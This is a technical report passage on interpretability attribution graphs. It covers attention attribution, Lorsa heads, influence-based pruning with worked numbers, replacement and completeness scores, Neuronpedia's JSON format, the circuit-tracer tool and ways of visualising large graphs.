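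They then repeated an Anthropic case study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, their method found 257 important neurons. They chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin", which match the groups of features in the Anthropic study. This match is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be, because the researchers knew which groups to expect when they chose the neurons. But changing the activations of any group except "state" did change the model's top answer.

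The 2026 results make neurons a serious alternative, especially for anyone who doesn't have the resources to train transcoders, but they don't show that neurons are better than cross-layer features. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, while Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer features only with neurons above a certain activation. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

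### Explaining where heads attend

All these graphs treat attention weights as constants, so they can't explain why Haiku attended to "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt or how it chose 1945 in the question about the Second World War. Ameisen and colleagues also graphed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in that graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend.

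Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a partial solution in July 2025. Before softmax, a head's attention score is

score = x(query) · W_QK · x(key),

where x(query) is the stream at the position that looks back, x(key) is the stream at the position it looks at, and the matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If features describe both vectors as sums, the score splits into one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. The table below uses invented numbers for a head at the second "Aunt" that looks at "Sally". The bias is a constant that is the same for every prompt.

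| query ↓ key → | Name of an aunt or uncle | Any first name |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The terms add up to a score of 4.5, most of which comes from the match between "Aunt" and the name of an aunt. The rest comes mainly from the head's general tendency to attend to names. With 100 active features on each side, the table would have 10,000 entries for one head and one pair of positions.

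The researchers also need to know which heads produced an edge, but there are too many routes to check between transcoder features several layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, a vector can pass through any one of them or stay in the stream at each layer, which gives 13⁵, or 371,293, routes across five layers, even before counting different positions. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and they can calculate each head's share directly. The disadvantage is that edges have to pass through the real, nonlinear MLPs again, and the edges that do are calculated from gradients that may apply only to the prompt in question.

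In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that the heads copying "Sally" attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" from the inputs these heads compared, Haiku predicted common aunt names instead. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt", mainly by matching features for first names with features for titles that precede names. To change the prediction, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending.

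For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active there. They attended to it more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. Experiments that weakened the "correct answer" features on B and added them to A or C supported this explanation. How the model identified 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes block the paths from the question to these features.

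They also found a mechanism they hadn't expected. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they didn't. Haiku apparently didn't work out the banana's colour and then compare it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

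The method explains attention scores, but softmax makes the attention on each position depend on the scores of every position. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of other words, and researchers still have to search for such effects by hand. The results described here also come from a small number of prompts on one model.

### Dividing heads into attention features

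Individual heads may also be the wrong units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that a head, like a neuron, can do several unrelated jobs, and that several heads may share one job. If so, the query-key table of a single head can be misleading.

Their research group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, trained a replacement for attention layers called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). Each Lorsa head reads one direction in the stream and writes one direction, so that at position i it has a single activation

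z(i) = Σ A(i, j) · v(j), summed over j ≤ i,

where v(j) is what the head reads at position j. The terms of the sum show which earlier tokens activated it. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads per layer replace the original 32, and only the 128 with the largest activations write at each position. Groups of heads share query and key matrices to save parameters, but each layer still has eight times as many parameters as the original.

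About 25% of the units He and colleagues found were spread over several original heads. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one Lorsa head performed induction only for the word "you" and corresponded about equally to two original heads. In their 24 tests comparing automatic interpretability scores, Lorsa heads did better than SAE features in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15.

For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama brought the first number to the last position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Anthropic had tried to train replacement attention layers before, and reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that some heads seemed to perform induction but the results overall were "somewhat messy".

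Since April 2026, researchers have been able to make graphs with both transcoder features and Lorsa heads on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the tool for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The tool shows Lorsa heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Clicking a triangle lists the pairs of query and key features that made the head attend where it did. The announcement gives no measurements of how well these graphs match the model.

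### Weights for the whole model

The virtual weight between two features at the same position doesn't depend on the prompt, so one could in principle draw a single graph for all prompts. For cross-layer features, the weight is

V(s, t) = [Σ d(s, ℓ)] · e(t),

summed over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads.

The main problem, which researchers call interference, is that nearly every pair of features has some connection, whether or not the model uses it. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, many linked features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together on rarer text, but a large weight doesn't mean that the model uses the connection.

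To filter out unused connections, they multiply each weight by the source's average activation, counting a token more heavily when the target is more active on it:

V × (average of a(s) · a(t)) / (average of a(t)).

Suppose V is 0.5 and the target is active on only two tokens, with activations of 1 and 3. The source's activations on those tokens are 2 and 4. The source's average activation, weighted by the target's, is (1 × 2 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) = 3.5, so the score is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. A source that is never active with the target scores zero even if V is 50. But the formula can give a high score to a pair with a tiny weight just because both features are often active at the same time.

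Another approach is to look only at features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these features made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5.

In the earliest layers, researchers can also compare a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues did this, without running any prompts, for a feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to certain European surnames, mainly Polish ones. Token embeddings explain less of what features in later layers respond to, because those layers read a residual stream that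 many other components have already added to.

Virtual weights also leave out every route through an attention head, because the route's strength depends on where the head attends on a given prompt. A graph made only of these weights shows how features interact at one token position, but not how information moves between positions.

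## Pruning the graph and writing it to a file

An attribution graph for a 20-token prompt can have thousands of feature nodes and several million edges. Most of these nodes and edges have almost no effect on the output, and pruning removes them before a program writes the graph to a file. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes pruning, clustering or other condensing as necessary for people to understand these graphs.

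### Calculating a node's influence

A simple rule would be to keep the nodes with the strongest direct edges to the output. But early features often act mainly through later ones, so this rule would remove the beginning of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead rank nodes by influence, which counts every path from a node to the output. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the edge weights into an adjacency matrix with targets as rows and sources as columns, and replace every weight with its absolute value.
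2. Divide each row by its total, so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. Call the result A.
3. Calculate B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Read each node's influence from the row of B that belongs to the output.

The strength of a path is the product of the normalised weights along it. A contains the strengths of one-edge paths, A² sums the strengths of two-edge paths, and so on. The series ends at the longest path because the graph has no cycles. The formula with the inverse gives the whole sum at once.

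Suppose a graph has two tokens (E1 and E2), two features (F1 and F2), one error node and one output. F1 receives 6 from E1 and −2 from E2. The absolute values sum to 8, so the normalised weights are 0.75 and 0.25. All other edges are positive. After normalising, F2 receives 0.75 from E2 and 0.25 from the error node, and the output receives 0.6 from F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from E1. No path has more than two edges, so B = A + A².

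| Node | Direct (A) | Through a feature (A²) | Influence (B) | Running total, as a share of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 32% |
| E1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 61% |
| E2 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 80.3% |
| F2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 96% |
| Error | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 100% |

E1 reaches the output directly and through F1, so its influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.55. E2 has no direct edge to the output but has one path through each feature, so its influence is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.375. This is larger than the influence of F2, which has a direct edge.

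If the graph has several possible next tokens as outputs, a node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows of B, weighted by each token's probability. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published mistakenly multiplies B by the column of output probabilities, which selects the outputs' columns instead of their rows. Outputs have no outgoing edges, so these columns contain only zeros, and anyone who copies the code will get an influence of 0 for every node. Multiplying the probabilities, written as a row, by B gives the average that the text describes.

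Ameisen and colleagues tested the ranking on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

### Removing nodes, then edges

The influences in the example add up to 1.9 instead of 1 because one path can count toward the influence of several nodes. For instance, the path from E1 through F1 to the output adds 0.45 to E1's influence and 0.45 to F1's. To prune the graph, the algorithm goes down the ranking and keeps nodes until their combined influence reaches a set share of this total, by default 80%.

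In the example, F1, E1 and E2 together reach 80.3%, so pruning removes F2 and the error node. This follows the definition in the file format described below, which keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold. The pseudocode keeps only nodes whose running total is at most 80%, so it would also remove E2. The difference of one node matters in such a small graph, but much less in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

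The algorithm then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target. An output has no influence on anything else, so the algorithm uses the output's probability instead. By default, it keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score.

The pseudocode normalises the weights again before this step. In the example, the output has lost its input from F2, so the remaining weights of 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.86 and 0.14. The four edges then have these scores:

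| Edge | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 to output | 1 × 0.86 | 0.86 |
| E1 to F1 | 0.86 × 0.75 | 0.64 |
| E2 to F1 | 0.86 × 0.25 | 0.21 |
| E1 to output | 1 × 0.14 | 0.14 |

The weakest edge makes up about 8% of the total, so a 98% threshold keeps all four edges. A 90% threshold would remove the direct edge from E1 to the output.

With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges, though the figures depend on the length of the prompt. If edges were spread evenly over the nodes, removing nine in ten nodes would remove about 99% of the edges, and the second step would then remove about four in five of the rest. At these rates, a graph with 4,700 features and 5 million edges would shrink to about 470 nodes and 10,000 edges.

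### Replacement and completeness scores

Pruning a graph makes it easier to read but removes part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the explanation remains. Both scores can also be computed for unpruned graphs.

The replacement score is the share of the output that the graph traces back to input tokens. Every backward path ends at a token or an error node, so the influences of these nodes add up to 1. In the full example, the error node has an influence of 0.075 and the tokens have 0.55 + 0.375 = 0.925, which is the replacement score.

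The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For every node with inputs, it takes the share of the inputs that comes from tokens or features and not from error nodes, and then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence. The output has a weight of 1. In the example, the output and F1 have no input from the error node, while F2 gets a quarter of its input from it:

completeness = (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.96.

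This score is more lenient because a feature with explained inputs still raises the score, even if tracing back from those inputs soon leads to an error node.

When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. Without F2, the output loses 0.3 of its input. The remaining paths carry 0.55 from E1 and 0.15 from E2, so the replacement score falls from 0.925 to 0.70. Completeness falls from 0.96 to (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1) / 1.6 = 0.81. Removing one feature has a large effect in a graph this small.

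In real graphs, the first nodes to go cost very little. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt in which the model completes the initials of the invented "International Advanced Security Group":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. There is no obvious place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They picked values that kept the important paths and gave graphs of a manageable size.

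The type of transcoder affects the replacement score much more than the completeness score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of 18L, their 18-layer research model:

| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

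Path length probably explains most of this gap. On their Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 edges for the two types of transcoder. If features and tokens account for about 80% of the input at each step, a path of 2.3 edges keeps 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 of the output. A path of 3.7 edges with 78% at each step keeps only 0.40. Both results are close to the actual scores. On 260 short passages of ordinary text, changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also brought the largest improvement. Adding more features helped too, but by less each time.

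Neither score measures the simplified diagrams in papers, which often show only about a dozen boxes. These diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem, so Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them.

### The effect of absolute values

The algorithm takes absolute values in the first step, so it treats an input that suppresses a feature the same way as one that activates it. In the example, E2 lowers the input of F1 from 6 to 4 and raises the input of F2. If the normalised weights kept their signs, the two paths from E2 would contribute −0.15 and +0.225, for a total of 0.075. The algorithm gives E2 an influence of 0.375, five times as much. A node can therefore rank high even when its effects on the output nearly cancel.

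The signs would cause a different problem in the normalising step. If a feature receives +10 and −9.9, its total input is 0.1, and dividing by that total would give shares of 100 and −99. These large shares would then multiply along every path through the feature.

Using absolute values also keeps strong suppressors in the graph. ACDC, the automatic method for component graphs, tended to drop the heads that worked against the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting all negative weights to zero, but a node that only suppresses others would then have no influence and disappear from the graph.

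Normalising discards the size of a node's total input, so an edge that supplies all of a feature's input gets a normalised weight of 1 whether it carries 0.5 or 50. The original adjacency matrix still contains the signs and sizes, so a program can use the normalised absolute values to decide what to keep and then save the original weights.

### Other pruning rules

Dunefsky and colleagues pruned their graphs as they built them, keeping only the N paths with the highest attributions at each step. Their algorithm then merges these paths into one graph, where a node's attribution is the sum over all distinct paths that start there. Because the algorithm selects paths individually, it can drop a node that has a hundred weak paths to the output but no strong one. Pruning with the influence matrix instead adds up all the paths before removing anything.

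*ADAG* (2026) presents a pipeline that keeps neurons whose attribution exceeds a fixed fraction of the target's value. Like the threshold for information flow routes, this cut-off can remove many weak contributors that matter together. The graph stays small, but most of the output may be left unexplained. A cumulative threshold instead keeps enough of these contributors to reach its set share.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method of Ameisen and colleagues to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step. FLUX has over a thousand image positions, so the same feature may appear as hundreds of nodes. There are too many edges to calculate them all, so the algorithm stops after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 processor.

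For features of the image, the median graph still had 10,356 nodes. Mazur and colleagues then merged nodes that stood for the same feature at different positions and added up their edges, which left about 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Pruning with thresholds of 80% and 98% reduced the nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the edges by a factor of about 10, to roughly 400 nodes and 30,000 to 40,000 edges. Node pruning removed less here than it did for Ameisen and colleagues, probably because Mazur and colleagues merged nodes first and never pruned error nodes.

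Merging positions can hide effects that cancel out. A feature that adds 2 at one position and subtracts 2 at another gets an edge of 0. Mazur and colleagues record where each feature was active, but a reader can't work out the separate effects from the activations.

They also use two types of error node. One represents what the transcoders failed to reproduce, and the other collects contributions from features that the search found but did not trace before it stopped. When a path ends at an error node, a reader can tell from its type whether the transcoder was inaccurate or the search stopped too early. The scores that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruned graphs combine both types of error.

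### What is in the exported file

Once a graph is small enough, a program can save it as JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields and lists. Neuronpedia, the website for exploring features, publishes a schema that defines the file's required and optional fields. The schema is based on Anthropic's original data format, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). Anyone can paste a graph into the website's validator to find errors and missing fields.

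Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires four sections:

| Section | Contents | Required fields |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | The prompt, the model and how someone made the graph | A short name for the graph (`slug`), the model (`scan`), the prompt and its tokens |
| `qParams` | The saved state of the viewer, such as pinned nodes and groups of nodes | None |
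| `nodes` | One entry per node | Two identifiers, feature number, layer, token position, type and label |
| `links` | One entry per edge | Source, target and weight |

This short sample has two nodes and one link. Feature 14110 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is real, and Neuronpedia labels it "say 8" because it tends to be active just before an 8. The prompt, token number and values are invented.

```json
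{
  "metadata": {
    "slug": "five-plus-three",
    "scan": "gemma-2-2b",
    "prompt": "5+3=",
    "prompt_tokens": ["5", "+", "3", "="],
    "feature_details": {
      "neuronpedia_source_set": "gemmascope-transcoder-16k"
    }
  },
  "qParams": {"pinnedIds": ["20_14110_3"]},
  "nodes": [
    {
      "node_id": "E_103_2",
      "feature": null,
      "layer": "E",
      "ctx_idx": 2,
      "feature_type": "embedding",
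      "jsNodeId": "E_103-2",
      "clerp": "3"
    },
    {
      "node_id": "20_14110_3",
      "feature": 99849625,
      "layer": 20,
      "ctx_idx": 3,
      "feature_type": "cross layer transcoder",
      "jsNodeId": "20_14110-0",
      "clerp": "say 8",
      "activation": 6.0
    }
  ],
  "links": [
    {"source": "E_103_2", "target": "20_14110_3", "weight": 4.2}
  ]
}
```

The link means the token "3" contributed 4.2 to the input of the feature at the equals sign. `ctx_idx` is the token position, counted from zero, and `clerp` is the label the viewer shows. The identifier `20_14110_3` combines the layer, the feature and the position. Every link includes its source and target, which avoids the confusion over rows and columns that an adjacency matrix can cause.

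A node can also have an activation and an influence value. The viewer uses the influence value to let readers prune the graph further, starting from a default threshold in the metadata. The schema doesn't specify whether this value is the node's own influence or the running total up to that node in the ranking, but a running total makes more sense to compare with a threshold such as 0.8.

`qParams` can store the pinned nodes, the groups (supernodes), the node the user last clicked and the layout of the subgraph, so one person can arrange a graph and send it to someone else, who opens the same view. These settings affect the display and don't change any edges.

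Other optional fields explain attention at Lorsa nodes, which are attention features that researchers can add to a graph alongside transcoder features. Each node can have a list of its most important pairs of query and key features, with a score for each pair, and separate lists of its most important query features and key features. Some of the listed features may have been pruned because they had little influence through ordinary edges. The `qk_only_nodes` section stores descriptions of these pruned features so that the viewer can label them without drawing them as isolated nodes.

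### Feature numbers and descriptions

In the sample, the `feature` field contains 99849625 instead of 14110. Every layer has its own features numbered from zero, so 14110 alone could refer to a feature in any layer. The Cantor pairing function combines the layer a and the feature b into a single number:

feature = (a + b)(a + b + 1) / 2 + b.

For layer 20 and feature 14110, this gives 14130 × 14131 / 2 + 14110 = 99,849,625. No other pair gives the same result, so a program can reverse the calculation. It first finds the largest n for which n(n + 1)/2 doesn't exceed 99,849,625, which is 14130. Subtracting 14130 × 14131 / 2 = 99,835,515 leaves the feature, 14110, and 14130 − 14110 gives the layer, 20.

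Neuronpedia requires this numbering when a graph uses the feature descriptions on its website. Researchers can instead host the descriptions themselves and put the base address in the metadata. The viewer then adds the feature number and `.json` to this address to find the right file.

A feature's description file contains passages of text on which the feature was active, sorted by activation strength, with an activation for every token. It can also list the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. The passages take up far more space than the feature's entry in the graph and are the same for every prompt, so storing them in the graph file would mean repeating them in every graph that contains the feature. With separate files, the viewer can load a description when the reader clicks on a node.

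Descriptions stored separately from the graph can also improve after the graph is exported. Lin reports that an older labelling method described feature 14110 as "citation numbers", while a new one that also uses the next token produced "say 8". An old graph that refers to the feature by number can show the new description without any change to the file. But two readers who open the same graph a year apart may see different descriptions, so researchers who base a claim on particular labels should save a copy of them.

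### From a prompt to the browser with circuit-tracer

The main open-source program for making these files is circuit-tracer. Anthropic names Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of its fellowship programme, as the developers. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe four steps:

1. `ReplacementModel.from_pretrained` loads a language model together with its transcoders.
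2. `attribute` runs the prompt and returns a raw graph with an adjacency matrix.
3. `create_graph_files` prunes the graph and writes the JSON files to a folder.
4. `serve` starts a small server on the user's own computer, and the graph opens in a browser.

In the second step, the program chooses which outputs to explain. It takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. Users can also ask it to explain the difference between two logits, as researchers often do with component graphs.

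The raw graph can be very large. At four bytes per entry, its adjacency matrix takes up 400 MB for 10,000 nodes and 10 GB for 50,000. To save memory and time, users can limit the number of features for which the program calculates incoming edges. The transcoders are often much bigger than the model, so the program keeps their decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. They tested the program on models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial models.

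For the third step, their example uses a node threshold of 0.8 and an edge threshold of 0.95. Ameisen and colleagues used an edge threshold of 0.98, which would keep more edges from the same raw graph. Anyone comparing two exported graphs should therefore first check that both have the same thresholds. The function accepts either a graph in memory or the path to a saved one, so a researcher who keeps the raw graph can prune it again with other settings.

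Users can pin, label and group nodes in the browser, and the interface stores this work in the web address. In one of the paper's examples, the address contains the pruning threshold, the identifiers of the pinned nodes, and a list for each group that gives its name followed by its nodes. A script can read the groups from the address and use them for interventions.

People who don't want to install anything can make graphs on Neuronpedia, which runs circuit-tracer on its own servers. In June 2025, Lin reported that this took a few seconds and that users had made almost 5,000 graphs. At first the website supported only Gemma 2 2B. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced graphs for Qwen3 4B and interventions in the interface. Neuronpedia has since reported that circuit-tracer also supports Top-K transcoders, which keep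 only a fixed number of the strongest features active.

Researchers can also upload graphs made with other programs if the model has an entry on the website and the file's `scan` field matches it. The first uploads included a GPT-2 small graph from the company Goodfire and a graph from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. An uploaded graph has the same grouping and sharing functions as one made on the website.

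### CLT-Forge and Graphviz

circuit-tracer needs a set of transcoders that somebody has already trained. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, present a library that also trains cross-layer transcoders and generates descriptions of their features. It passes the trained transcoder to circuit-tracer, which calculates and prunes the graph, so the two libraries use the same attribution method. CLT-Forge then shows the result in its own interface, which it builds with Dash, a Python tool for interactive web pages. Draye and colleagues intended it as a simpler alternative to Neuronpedia that researchers can easily modify. Users can group features, connect the groups with edges of their own and run interventions on a whole group.

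As a test, Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers, about a million in all. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The telephone graph had lower scores, 0.61 and 0.80, although Ameisen and colleagues used ten times as many features as the Llama transcoder has. This doesn't show that CLT-Forge trains better transcoders, because the models and prompts were different and an easy prompt can give a high score. One of the paper's graphs, with a replacement score of 0.77, is for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'.

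For a fixed picture in a paper, Graphviz may be enough. Its text format, DOT, needs only one line per edge:

`"E_103_2" -> "20_14110_3" [label="4.2"];`

A short script can convert the nodes and links of a JSON file into such lines, and Graphviz then calculates the positions and draws the graph as an image or PDF. In DOT, the `weight` attribute controls how short and straight the layout program draws an edge, and it can't be negative. The measured effect should go into the edge's label, thickness or colour instead.

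Graphviz doesn't load feature descriptions, and its images have no controls for pruning or grouping. It works well for a graph already reduced to 10 or 20 nodes. For hundreds of nodes, the JSON file and an interactive viewer are more practical.

### What a reader can't recover from the file

A pruned file contains no ordinary edges from the nodes that pruning removed. Readers can prune the graph further, but to see more of it they need the raw graph or have to run the model again. The schema makes the pruning thresholds optional, so a file may not show how much is missing. The schema also has no fields for the replacement and completeness scores, and readers can't calculate the original values because the file lacks the removed inputs.

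Adding up a feature's incoming edges doesn't show how much pruning removed. If they total 4.2 and the feature's activation is 6, the remaining 1.8 may have come from pruned edges or from the transcoder's bias, a constant that the file doesn't include. Pruning may also have removed strong positive and negative edges that nearly cancelled, in which case the total would look almost complete.

Each link has a single weight for all the routes between two nodes, so the file doesn't show which attention heads carried the information from the token "3" to the equals sign. To find out, a researcher needs the attention weights and the model's OV matrices. Only the optional attention fields help explain why a head attended to that position.

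The file also isn't enough to calculate a graph for another prompt, because it lacks the transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors. It may not even identify the transcoder precisely. The `scan` field gives only the model, and the fields for the transcoder's address and the version of the program that made the graph are optional. The node type can also mislead, because the schema's examples include "cross layer transcoder" but no separate name for features of per-layer transcoders. A graph is easier to reproduce if the person sharing it fills in these optional fields and includes the raw graph with the pruned file.

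## Drawing the graph, and why large ones are hard to read

An exported attribution graph gives the layer and token position of every node, and the usual viewers use both to place the node on the page. The prompt's tokens run from left to right along the bottom, the layers are stacked above them, and the possible next tokens sit at the top of the last column. The LM Transparency Tool arranges information-flow routes the same way.

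In this layout, edges always point upwards and never to the left. Vertical edges stay at one token position, while slanted edges must pass through at least one attention head, because only heads move information between positions. Readers can therefore see which words contributed to the output and roughly how early the model used them. When 18L, the 18-layer research model, completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues find three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and meet at the last position.

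The last column tends to get crowded. In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", most of the computation takes place at the equals sign. Suppose a pruned graph has 470 nodes, half of them at the last of 20 positions, in a model with 18 layers. If the drawing is 1,500 pixels wide, each column gets 75 pixels, and the nodes in the last column, about 13 per row, would be less than 6 pixels apart.

A node's height can also mislead. The viewer places a cross-layer feature at the layer where it reads the residual stream, but the feature may write to every later layer, and each of its outgoing edges sums the effects of all these writes. A feature near the bottom may therefore have much of its effect near the top. Position is even less reliable in the simplified diagrams in papers, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that in some of theirs a box's position is unrelated to token positions.

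### Node-link drawings, matrices and Sankey diagrams

A node-link drawing, which shows nodes as dots and edges as lines, is the natural choice for following a path. Its main weakness is that lines cross. If ten nodes in one row all connect to ten nodes in the next, the 100 edges cross 2,025 times, regardless of the order of the nodes in each row. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is too much to interpret at once. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, for example, has an average of 67 incoming edges per node and connects almost half of all possible pairs.

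An adjacency matrix has no crossings because every edge has its own cell. With cells 3 pixels wide and high, a matrix for 300 nodes fits into 900 by 900 pixels. Readers can quickly check whether one node feeds into another, and a nearly full row shows a node with many inputs. Paths are much harder to follow. To trace the path from "Jordan" to "basketball" in the four-node matrix at the start of this report, a reader finds the 2 in column T, row M, then the 1.5 in column M, row B, and then the 3 in column B, row L. In a matrix for 300 nodes, each step means finding the right column among 300, and rows 3 pixels high leave no room for labels.

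A Sankey diagram shows quantities as the widths of bands, which only works if what enters a node equals what leaves it. Influence has this property, unlike raw attribution weights, because its calculation starts with the whole output and divides it among the inputs at each step. In the six-node pruning example, the output's band has a width of 1 and splits into 0.6 for F1, 0.3 for F2 and 0.1 for E1. F1's band then splits into 0.45 for E1 and 0.15 for E2, and F2's into 0.225 for E2 and 0.075 for the error node. E2 suppresses F1, but the band between them would be just as wide if E2 activated F1 equally strongly, so the diagram needs colour to show the sign. Large graphs also have too many bands to read. If 5,000 edges pass a given height and the whole flow is 1,000 pixels wide, the average band is a fifth of a pixel wide.

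| Drawing | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Node-link | Paths, and where in the prompt they start | Individual edges, once many of them cross |
| Adjacency matrix | Whether two nodes are connected, and which nodes have many inputs | Paths of more than one or two edges |
| Sankey | How a total divides among a few large routes | Suppression, and routes that carry little |

Most questions about an attribution graph are about paths, so it makes sense for viewers to use node-link drawings and show only some of the edges at a time. A matrix is better for comparing two graphs with the same nodes, because each edge stays in the same place.

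### Layered layout and edge bundling

Layout programs can remove some of the crossings. Graphviz's standard program for directed graphs uses layered layout, which has four steps:

1. Assign each node to a row so that all edges point the same way.
2. Wherever an edge skips rows, add an invisible point in each row that it passes.
3. Reorder the nodes and points within each row to reduce crossings, for instance by moving each one towards the average position of its neighbours in the next row. Repeat this up and down the graph.
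4. Set the exact positions and draw the long edges through their invisible points.

Suppose a lower row contains nodes A, B and C and an upper row contains D, E and F, with edges from A to F, B to E and C to D. These edges cross three times, and reversing the upper row removes every crossing. But if D, E and F belong to different token positions, reversing them puts the words of the prompt in the wrong order. An attribution-graph viewer that keeps the tokens in order can rearrange only nodes with the same layer and position, so most of the crossings remain. Laying out a small graph with Graphviz instead gives cleaner lines but may lose the order of the prompt.

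Edge bundling leaves the nodes in place and bends edges with similar routes together. This clears space and shows where most edges run, but it hides which source connects to which target. Ten edges that link ten sources to ten targets one-to-one can look much like 100 edges that link every source to every target. This often matters in an attribution graph, because a claim about a mechanism usually depends on particular edges.

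### Tracing a path in the browser

Instead of trying to make the whole graph legible, Ameisen and colleagues designed an interactive viewer for tracing a few paths at a time. It loads the details of a node only when the reader needs them and makes it easy to return to nodes already examined. A typical session goes like this:

1. Select the output token to explain. Pointing at a node or clicking on it brings up more information.
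2. Look at the node's incoming edges. Every link in the file has a weight, so the viewer can rank a node's inputs and outputs by strength.
3. Select one of the strongest inputs and read its description, including the passages of text on which the feature was active.
4. Hold Cmd or Ctrl and click to pin the node to a subgraph, a separate and much smaller drawing in which readers can also combine nodes into groups.
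5. Repeat this until the path reaches an input token or an error node.

Changing the pruning threshold changes how many nodes the graph shows. Because the threshold is arbitrary, it is sensible to check that a path remains at more than one setting before relying on it.

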